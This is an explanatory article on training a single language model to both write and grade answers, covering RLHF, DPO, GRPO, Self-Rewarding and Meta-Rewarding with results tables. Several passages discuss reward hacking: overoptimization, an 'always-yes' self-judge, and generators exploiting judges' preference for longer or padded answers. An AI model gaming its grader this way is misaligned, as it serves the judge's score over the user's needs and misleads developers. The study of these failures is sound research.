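# Training one language model to write answers and to judge them

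## Generators, judges and what it means to keep them separate

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens, which teaches it to continue a text, and then post-train it to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard arrangement, the scorer is a second model trained only to score. Since 2024, several groups have trained a single model to do both jobs.

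The generator is the model that writes the answer (papers also call it the policy, the actor or the solver), and the judge is the model that scores it. A verifier is a judge that only decides whether an answer is correct or meets a stated requirement. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise, and it comes from the judge's score or from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests. Generator and judge are roles, which can be filled by two networks or by one. When one network fills both, the roles share the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and differ only in the prompt.

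### Training on a reward

In one step of reinforcement learning, the generator receives a prompt $x$ and samples an answer $y$. A judge or an automatic check returns a reward $r(x,y)$. The training algorithm then moves the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator gives to that answer. The gradient points toward weights under which $y$ is more probable, and the reward sets how far to go. In practice most algorithms first subtract a baseline, roughly the reward to be expected on that prompt, so that only better-than-expected answers become more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive why this is safe: the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and makes it much less noisy.

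The standard pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held some 13,000 prompts.
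2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The developers trained a reward model, a judge that outputs a single number, with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ on every pair. Here $y_w$ is the answer that ranked higher, $y_l$ the one that ranked lower, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The difference between two scores then stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other.
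3. The developers trained the generator to raise that number, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They subtracted a penalty that grows as the generator's probabilities drift away from those of the model from step 1.

The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout step 3. It is a frozen judge, so the same answer would get the same score at the start of the run and at the end. The method worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

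Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It needs only preference pairs, meaning two answers to one prompt with one marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best generator for a given reward, under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has a known form. Solving that form for the reward gives

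$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the generator directly until this implicit reward ranks the better answer in each pair higher. Someone or something still has to decide which answer is better.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes a different model, the value model. PPO uses this model, which is typically about as large as the generator, to predict the reward, and takes its baseline from that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question (64 in that work) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. GRPO weights answer $i$ by $(r_i-\mathrm{mean})/\mathrm{std}$, the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the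 group mean. Adding the same amount to every score in a group therefore doesn't change the update, and a judge that gives all the answers the same score contributes nothing to it.

LLM-as-a-judge means prompting a language model to grade a text, usually with a written rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The judge may score one answer, compare two or rank a list, and these formats can give conflicting results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that an answer with a score of 5 may lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4. Giving the judge outside information helps a good deal. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer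 in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

In best-of-N, the generator writes N answers and the system returns the one the judge scores highest, without training anything. A judge that works well for this may not work well for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-N, but that in RLHF such a judge can do worse than a less accurate one. Accuracy here measures only whether the scores are in the right order, while a training update also depends on how far apart they are.

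### Why developers merged the roles

One complaint is that a frozen judge cannot improve along with the generator. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, describe the frozen reward model as a bottleneck because its quality depends on a limited stock of human preference data and does not improve while the generator trains. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, use the term "competence mismatch" for the problem of a generator that keeps improving while its judge stays the same. The problem is also statistical, since a reward model learns from answers written by an earlier generator, and its scores become less reliable as training moves the current generator away from that kind of answer.

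The complaint is fair, but it applies to freezing the judge, not to having two models. A separate judge can keep up with the generator if developers keep retraining it. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat steps 2 and 3 of their method, collecting new comparisons on the current generator and training a new reward model on them. Anthropic retrained its preference models about every week on fresh human feedback, according to Wang and colleagues. DeepSeekMath also retrained its reward model on the generator's recent output, mixed with 10% of older data, and the generator improved markedly, mostly in the first round.

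The second complaint is about the resources that separation requires. Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the generator, a reference copy for the penalty, the reward model and the value model. In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) also point to the delay and cost of running an external judge, which continue after training if the finished system uses the judge to check its answers. Human preference labels are expensive too, and Lu and colleagues object that the usual pipeline uses them to train only the judge and uses instruction-following examples to train only the generator, although one model could learn from both.

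How much memory is saved by using one model as both generator and judge depends on the separate models it replaces. GRPO already does without a value model, and a separate judge can be far smaller than its generator. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for every generator, including the one with 175 billion. A model that judges itself also can't have a judge larger than itself, which can be useful. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing generators of 4 billion parameters against judges of up to 14 billion, and found that judges larger than the generator still brought gains.

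As for data, merging does not obviously get around the shortage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified setting in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that training on $M$ comparisons can raise average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

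where $K$ limits how far the generator may move from its starting point and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 40%. In their experiments with real language models, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely. The bound holds however one uses the comparisons, so moving the judge inside the generator would not lift it. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A pretrained model presumably holds some information of its own about what makes an answer good, and developers of self-judging models are betting on it.

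### What separation provides

Modular separation means keeping the generator and the judge as separate models that developers can train, inspect, test and replace independently. It has four benefits, some more dependable than others.

The most basic benefit of a separate judge is that it can stay fixed while the generator trains. Against a frozen judge, the generator can raise its reward only by changing its answers. The higher reward can still be misleading. When a generator trains too hard against an imperfect judge, its score keeps climbing while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls, a problem that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named overoptimization. But a frozen judge's flaws don't change during the run, which makes them easier for a researcher to look for, and its early and late scores are on the same scale. With a live judge, whose weights change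 during the same run that uses its scores, reward may rise because the answers got better or because the grading got easier. The extreme case is always-yes collapse, in which a shared judge approves nearly everything, so reward rises while answers get worse.

A separate judge may also make different errors from the generator's. If a generator has learned a false fact, a judge with the same weights is likely to accept it, while a judge with a different training history might not. Separate weights don't guarantee different errors, however. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, built their reward model from a fine-tuned GPT-3, the same family of model that it scored. Early evidence on whether models favour their own answers was mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher,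 while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

Developers can also test and replace a separate judge on its own. *JudgeBench* (2024) used the same judging prompt with different models to isolate how well each one judges. Anthropic's developers used a second judge to check the first. Wang and colleagues recount that the developers split their preference data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and trained generators against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward. There, the judge that supplied the reward was scoring the generator's answers too highly, which the training reward alone could not have shown.

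Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples is not enough, however. The best evidence again comes from swapping. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give one immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate-verdict judges trained generators to a higher peak, as rated by a larger reference judge that is itself a learned model. With 4-billion-parameter models in both roles, the generator trained with the immediate-verdict judge peaked at 961 points on an Elo scale (a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons). The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, but choosing a judge by test accuracy would still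 usually have meant choosing the worse trainer.

The last benefit of separation is that the generator isn't taught how its answers are graded. In the RLHF pipeline, its training includes a number for each answer but no rubric or examples of grading. It can still learn by trial and error which answers score well, and so could learn to exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, and Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time. A merged model can learn what scores well more directly, because the same weights are trained to grade. Yuan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because practice at judging may improve the writing. But it could also help the model produce answers that suit the judge rather than the user.

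### Degrees of merging

Developers give up this separation to different degrees. In the mildest form, one model learns both skills, but its verdicts never count toward its reward, so it cannot raise that reward by judging leniently. Liu and colleagues' SPARK works this way. The model attempts problems with known answers, and a simple rule gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same model then judges whether an attempt is correct, or which of two is better, and these judgments are also checked against the known answers. Sharing weights can still have drawbacks. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal, 2026) applied the method to a 3-billion-parameter coding model and found better performance in training but no matching gain on problems held back for testing.

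In a closer form of merging, used in Self-Rewarding Language Models, each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) judges the training data for the next one. It writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the next checkpoint. The judge's weights stay fixed while each batch of pairs is made and change between rounds.

The generator and judge are most closely coupled in live self-judging. In Lu and colleagues' URPO, the model writes a group of answers to an open-ended request, and the same weights then score the whole group. A GRPO update uses those scores to change the generator and the judge together. This avoids the problem of a frozen judge falling behind the generator, but it also removes the fixed target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a generator and judge that adapt to each other without external grounding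 can settle on shared shortcuts instead of the intended goal.

A system's place on this range depends on which model's weights produce the judgments, when those weights change, and what outside signal remains. An outside signal is information about quality that does not come from the model being trained, such as human labels, reference answers, program checks or another model's verdicts.

| System | Whose weights judge? | When do they change? | What outside signal remains? |
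|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT | A separate reward model's | Only between runs, if developers retrain it | Human rankings |
| Liu and colleagues' SPARK | None for the reward; a rule compares answers | The model's judging skill changes with every update but does not set the reward | Known answers |
| Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models | The previous checkpoint's | Between rounds | Human-written and human-ranked examples at the start |
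| Lu and colleagues' URPO | The generator's own, as they stand | With every update | Preference rankings and reference answers, mixed into training |

The last question can have more than one answer within a single run. URPO rewards answers to mathematics problems using a reference answer, and responses to open-ended requests using only the model's own scores. Human preferences affect those scores indirectly, through what the model has learned about judging from the ranked examples in the same batches.

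## Self-Rewarding Language Models, which score their own answers

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published a method in which each checkpoint grades the training data for the next. They treated grading an answer against a rubric as one more instruction for the model to follow. They started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters.

### Teaching one model both jobs

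The researchers first fine-tuned the model on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them. One set, the instruction examples, contained 3,200 top-ranked answers to opening questions in English.

The judging examples took more work, because Open Assistant has rankings but no written evaluations. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the instruction examples alone and had it write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each ranked answer. They kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The model gave so many 4s that they also removed some of the evaluations with that score. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

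When the researchers left out these 1,630 examples, the model did not always use the required format and gave most answers a score of 4. Answers with equal scores can't form a preference pair, so the first round produced only 541 pairs and the second 429. The resulting models still improved on their starting point, but far less than models trained to judge.

### One round of the loop

A round turns new prompts into preference pairs and then trains on them:

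1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a finished chat model from Meta, writes a new prompt after seeing eight examples. The researchers filter out prompts that are too similar to existing ones.
2. The current checkpoint samples four answers to the prompt.
3. The same checkpoint grades every answer three times, because sampled grades vary, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the researchers drop the prompt.
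5. DPO trains the current checkpoint on all the pairs, which produces the next checkpoint.

The grading prompt uses an additive five-point rubric. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a comprehensive, well-organised answer clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. The fifth is for an answer that fits the user's question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and includes nothing unnecessary. The rubric has no explicit point for correctness, although the expert knowledge criterion comes close.

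The form of the rubric greatly affected how well the model judged answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt, in which the model picks one of five described grades. With that prompt, the model ordered pairs of answers as humans had in only 26.6% of cases, compared with 65.1% for the same model with the additive rubric.

The low scores matter as well as the high ones. In a variant without preference pairs, the researchers collected 11,254 answers that the model had given a perfect 5 and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The extra data didn't improve the model: GPT-4 preferred its answers in 29% of comparisons and the baseline's in 30%.

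### Results from M1 to M3

Yuan and colleagues call the pretrained model M0 and the model fine-tuned on the human data M1. M2 and M3 come from the loop, so only two of the paper's three iterations use the model's own scores.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | 3,200 instruction and 1,630 judging examples | 3,964 pairs that M1 judged | 6,942 pairs that M2 judged |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
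| Agreement with human rankings, by pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. For each one, GPT-4 chooses between the tested model's answer and one by GPT-4 Turbo. M3's win rate of 20.44% put it ahead of Claude 2 and one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time. In direct comparisons, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts, lost on 12.5%, and tied on the rest.

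The judging results attracted as much interest, because the model seemed to become a better judge even though none of the pairs that produced M2 and M3 involved grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, and that this improved its grading. But most of the improvement came before self-training. A model fine-tuned on the instruction examples alone agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, and adding the 1,630 judging examples raised this to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added three points. The test set was small, and the share of top-scored answers that humans had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. Self-training probably improved the judge a little, and clearly didn't make it worse.

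The gains in writing did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, where the model made no progress on AlpacaEval. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Scores on several standard benchmarks fell slightly from M1 to M3, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed flat. The researchers point out that their prompts had little to do with these tests, and that several of the tests measure the probability of a fixed answer, which is far from what the training targeted.

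The researchers also checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Three annotators compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and a majority vote decided each comparison. Later checkpoints had a larger advantage over the baseline, as they did in GPT-4's judgments. However, the annotators were the researchers, and they could still see which answer was longer.

### Longer answers and higher scores

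The average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. Their rubric gives points for coverage, which is easier to achieve in a longer answer, and any bias toward longer answers in GPT-4's judgments would have raised the measured win rate further.

Three months later, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length. Its rankings correlate at 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Many proprietary models moved up after the correction because they tended to write shorter answers. The models that fell the most were open ones trained with RLHF. This fits the hypothesis that developers of open models had, deliberately or not, exploited the benchmark's bias towards longer answers.

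Later attempts to repeat the self-rewarding experiment report both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate, and their results differ on how much of the gain remains after controlling for length. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the original. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, while the average answer length grew from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round but fell to 24.01% by the third, leaving a gain of about half a percentage point.

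Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, got better results with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 5.96% to 19.69%, and the length-controlled rate from 8.73% to 19.92%. They used GPT-4o to help build their judging examples, so their judge may have been better at the start. The loop can therefore produce gains that don't come only from longer answers, but a rise in the ordinary win rate is poor evidence of such gains.

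### How much of the process is merged

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, M1 grades all the answers before DPO begins, so the grades stay fixed while M2 is trained on them. M2 cannot raise its own reward by grading more generously, because its grades affect only M3's training.

A lenient judge also does a different kind of harm here than in live self-judging. If it gave every answer full marks, it would produce no preference pairs, and training would stop for lack of data. The run that left out judging examples came close to this.

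The method also relies on other models. Llama 2-Chat writes the prompts, and it was itself trained on many human annotations. It may not be needed, since M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts in a small test of 30 cases, although M2 and M3 often went on to answer their own prompts.

During DPO, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop training, so an outside judge helped choose which weights became M2 and M3. An earlier Claude model had wrongly preferred padded lists in the test by Zheng and colleagues. If Claude 2 had a similar weakness, this selection may have added to the growth in answer length.

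The loop also does not train the model's judging after the first stage. The preference pairs contain only ordinary answers, not judgments, so any change in judging is a side effect. Meta-Rewarding trains judging too, by having the model grade its own judgments.

It is also unclear how much the self-judging contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment but replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate judge, Auto-J. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J led to about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version led to clearly better ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from repeatedly sampling answers, ranking them and training on the pairs, and that a separate judge can do the ranking just as well.

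### Why the gains may run out

Yuan and colleagues expected their method to saturate eventually but didn't run it long enough to see when. Wang, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gradient of the DPO loss. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

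where $\hat r$ is the amount by which the implicit reward of $y_w$ exceeds that of $y_l$. The expression in square brackets makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, its two terms almost cancel, and the pair has little effect on the weights.

Self-rewarding tends to produce such pairs, because both answers come from the same checkpoint. As the model improves, its worst answer improves too, and training also makes its answers less varied. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers of every round, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The AlpacaEval win rate was still rising in the fourth round, so training had not collapsed, but scores on two other benchmarks had started to fall.

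The remedy is to have the initial model answer the prompts in each round too. If its worst answer scores below the current model's worst, that answer becomes the rejected half of the pair. This change alone raised the final win rate from 19.69% to 29.06%. The full method also trains a temporary next checkpoint to supply better answers for the chosen half. It reached 29.44% in two rounds, each of which takes about twice as much training.

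### Judging mathematics one step at a time

The original loop was weakest in mathematics, and one likely reason is that a long solution is hard to score accurately with a single number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o as the judge. Its agreement with human evaluators was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step of a solution. The team therefore rebuilt the loop around single steps.

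The model writes a solution one step at a time. For each step, it samples six candidates and compares them in pairs, given the problem and the earlier steps. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best candidate becomes the next step, and the best and worst together form a preference pair. If all six candidates have the same score, the model discards the previous step and tries again. DPO then trains the model to prefer the better step given everything that came before it. The later rounds needed few problems (400, 800 and 1,200) because every solution yields several pairs.

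This loop relied more on outside help at the start than Yuan and colleagues' did. To produce the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate model to label reasoning steps as good or bad, using an existing dataset of labelled steps. They then used OpenAI's o1 to compare pairs of steps and explain each choice. They kept a comparison only if o1's choice matched the labelling model's and stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two steps. The first stage of training used about 4,200 of these examples and 28,889 worked solutions that o1 had divided into steps.

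The researchers ran both loops on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Model and method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters, whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
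| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Judging by steps gives a higher average score at both sizes, but the difference is less certain than the averages suggest. Two of the six benchmarks are competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems, and they count as much as the large ones. For the 72-billion-parameter model, about four-fifths of the gain from judging by steps comes from solving eight more problems on these two sets. The drop for whole answers between M3 and M4 comes from six problems on the same sets. On MATH, a larger benchmark, the bigger model improved by only one point, from 75.6% to 76.6%. The smaller model's rise on MATH from 69.5% to 73.3% is better evidence that the method works.

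The models did not become better judges during self-training. On 500 held-out comparisons, the smaller model was 92.8% accurate after the first stage and 92.2% at the end, and the larger model was 95.6% accurate both times. Before the first stage, with three examples in the prompt, they had scored 57.2% and 73.4%. Their judging skill thus came almost entirely from the examples supplied by the labelling model and o1. Self-training then used that skill to improve the solutions, so an accurate judge may be enough for several rounds even if it does not improve.

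Length changed here too. On MATH, the larger model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the model's preferences as a judge.

### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can judge an answer in two ways. It can grade the answer in words when prompted, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. It also has DPO's implicit reward, which needs no grading prompt and is high if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model. If self-rewarding works as intended, both methods should favour the same answers.

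Zhou and colleagues ran the standard loop on Mistral-7B for three rounds and compared the two verdicts on the same pairs after each round. On newly generated pairs, the verdicts conflicted in 49.53%, 50.33% and 52.47% of cases, about as often as if both had been chosen at random.

The conflict was almost as common on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. DPO pushes the implicit reward towards the labels in its training data, which the previous checkpoint had produced using the grading prompt. So when the new checkpoint was given the grading prompt, its verdicts differed from those labels about half the time. Either many of the old labels or many of the new verdicts were wrong, so the model had trained, or was about to train, on bad data. A test on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, suggests that the prompted judge was at fault. It was right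 about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B, no better than chance, and about 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama 2 70B was a much stronger judge in the original experiment, so the result may not apply to large models.

The implicit reward can also be an unreliable judge. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used it because models with about 7 billion parameters graded poorly when prompted. Llama 2 at this size still fell from 49.35% to 40.08% average accuracy on five benchmarks in two rounds. The same procedure raised the average to 59.35% when an external reward model and the benchmarks' own answer labels replaced the self-judge, which shows that the drop came from the self-judge's labels and not the training method.

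They argue that the loop forces the model to choose between answers of similar quality, so the label is close to arbitrary. DPO treats the label as certain, and the next checkpoint judges with the arbitrary preference it learned. In the newer Llama 3, successive checkpoints ranked the same answers in nearly unrelated orders. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.22 between the first two checkpoints and −0.08 between the next two.

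CREAM uses this inconsistency to decide how far to trust the labels. The current and previous checkpoints both rank the answers, and the average $\tau$ over all prompts gives a consistency rate $C=(\tau+1)/2$. The new loss is

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+\succ y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-\succ y^+),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that the current checkpoint ranks highest and $y^-$ the one it ranks lowest. If the rankings match perfectly, this is ordinary DPO. If they are unrelated, $C$ is one half, and training pulls the implicit rewards of the two answers together instead of apart. With this loss Llama 3 rose from 80.24% to 83.37%, but Llama 2 only from 49.35% to 50.51%. Caution about bad labels prevented the collapse without supplying the information that the external judge had.

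Zhou and colleagues instead compare the two judges within a single checkpoint. They add a loss that pulls the two verdicts towards each other whenever at least one is confident, and they apply DPO only to pairs on which both judges agree. The model produces new verdicts at every training step, so the judge changes as the model trains, unlike in the original loop. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% over three rounds. Plain self-rewarding ended at 10.74%, and training against a separate reward model at 15.91%.

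Consistency probably doesn't explain all of this, because the method also averages over several grading prompts, swaps the order of the answers and penalises length. When the researchers repeated the third round without the consistency loss, the win rate still rose from 18.49% to 22.69%. Agreement did help to identify good labels, since on RewardBench the verdicts on which both judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone. But both verdicts come from the same weights and can share a mistake, and detecting it requires labels from outside the model.

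## Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its judgments

Self-rewarding trains only the generator. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set out to train the judge too. They argued that if the judge doesn't improve, the generator will soon stop improving or start to exploit the judge's mistakes. Four of them had also worked on self-rewarding. They released the method in July 2024, and it appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

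Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, the meta-judge, which reads two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The chosen and rejected judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers. The same model performs all three roles, with only the prompt changed.

### Three roles in one round

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from human rankings. Four rounds of self-training followed, each on 5,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written. A full round works like this:

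1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. As the judge, it grades every answer 11 times with the same additive five-point rubric as in self-rewarding. The average is the answer's score.
3. A rule that considers both score and length picks a better and a worse answer. These form a preference pair for the generator.
4. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 scores vary the most, since this is where the judge is least certain.
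5. As the meta-judge, the model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time. It sees the prompt, the answer, the rubric and both judgments, explains which judgment follows the rubric more accurately, and names a winner.
6. The wins and losses give every judgment an Elo score. The judgments with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair for the judge.
7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs, which produces the next checkpoint.

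Meta-Rewarding takes a lot of computation. In each round, the model grades seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts 11 times, which makes as many as 385,000 judgments. The 11 judgments of one answer form 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders. For one answer per prompt, that makes 550,000 comparisons.

The two orders are there because language models often favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes last. Wu and colleagues also weight the wins to correct for this. If $w_1$ is the number of comparisons won by the judgment in first position and $w_2$ the number won by the one in second position, a win counts for

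$$\omega_1=\frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}\ \text{ in first position and }\ \omega_2=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}\ \text{ in second.}$$

So if the first position wins 60% of the time, a win from there counts for 0.4 and a win from the second position for 0.6. Adding up the weighted wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$ gives a number $B_{mn}$, and the Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n}B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n).$$

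This is the same idea used to train a reward model on human comparisons, except that the meta-judge makes the comparisons. The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded a set length.

As in self-rewarding, the weights change only between rounds. The outside signal is also much the same: human rankings behind the judging examples, prompts from another model, and whatever Llama 3 had learned in Meta's own post-training. Unlike in self-rewarding, the preference pairs also train the model to judge, but none contains a comparison of two judgments, so the meta-judge receives no training of its own.

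### The length rule

Answers had more than doubled in length in the original self-rewarding experiment. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar scores as equally good and use length to choose among them. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to one prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score of at least

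$$(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score of at most

$$(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}.$$

Suppose the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The upper threshold is then $0.6\times5+0.4\times3=4.2$, and the lower one is $0.6\times3+0.4\times5=3.8$. The rule picks the shortest answer that scored 4.2 or more and rejects the longest that scored 3.8 or less. It can therefore pick a short answer that scored 4.3 over a longer one that scored 5. With $\rho=0$, only the scores matter, as in the original loop.

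In the fourth round of Meta-Rewarding, answers averaged 2,212 characters with $\rho=0$ and 2,003 with $\rho=0.4$. The starting model's answers averaged 1,943, so length barely grew over the whole run with $\rho=0.4$. Discarding pairs whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters worked less well. In the fourth round of plain self-rewarding, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 32.90%, compared with 35.49% under the length rule.

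The rule corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers without removing it, and newer judges still have this bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judge models, found that most of them favoured longer answers more than people did, on most criteria and in most languages.

### How much the answers improved

Wu and colleagues compared Meta-Rewarding with self-rewarding, starting both from the same model. They used AlpacaEval 2, with its correction for answer length, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts. GPT-4 judges the answers in both.

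| Win rate | Llama 3 as released | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | 22.92% | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | 22.92% | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 20.6% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
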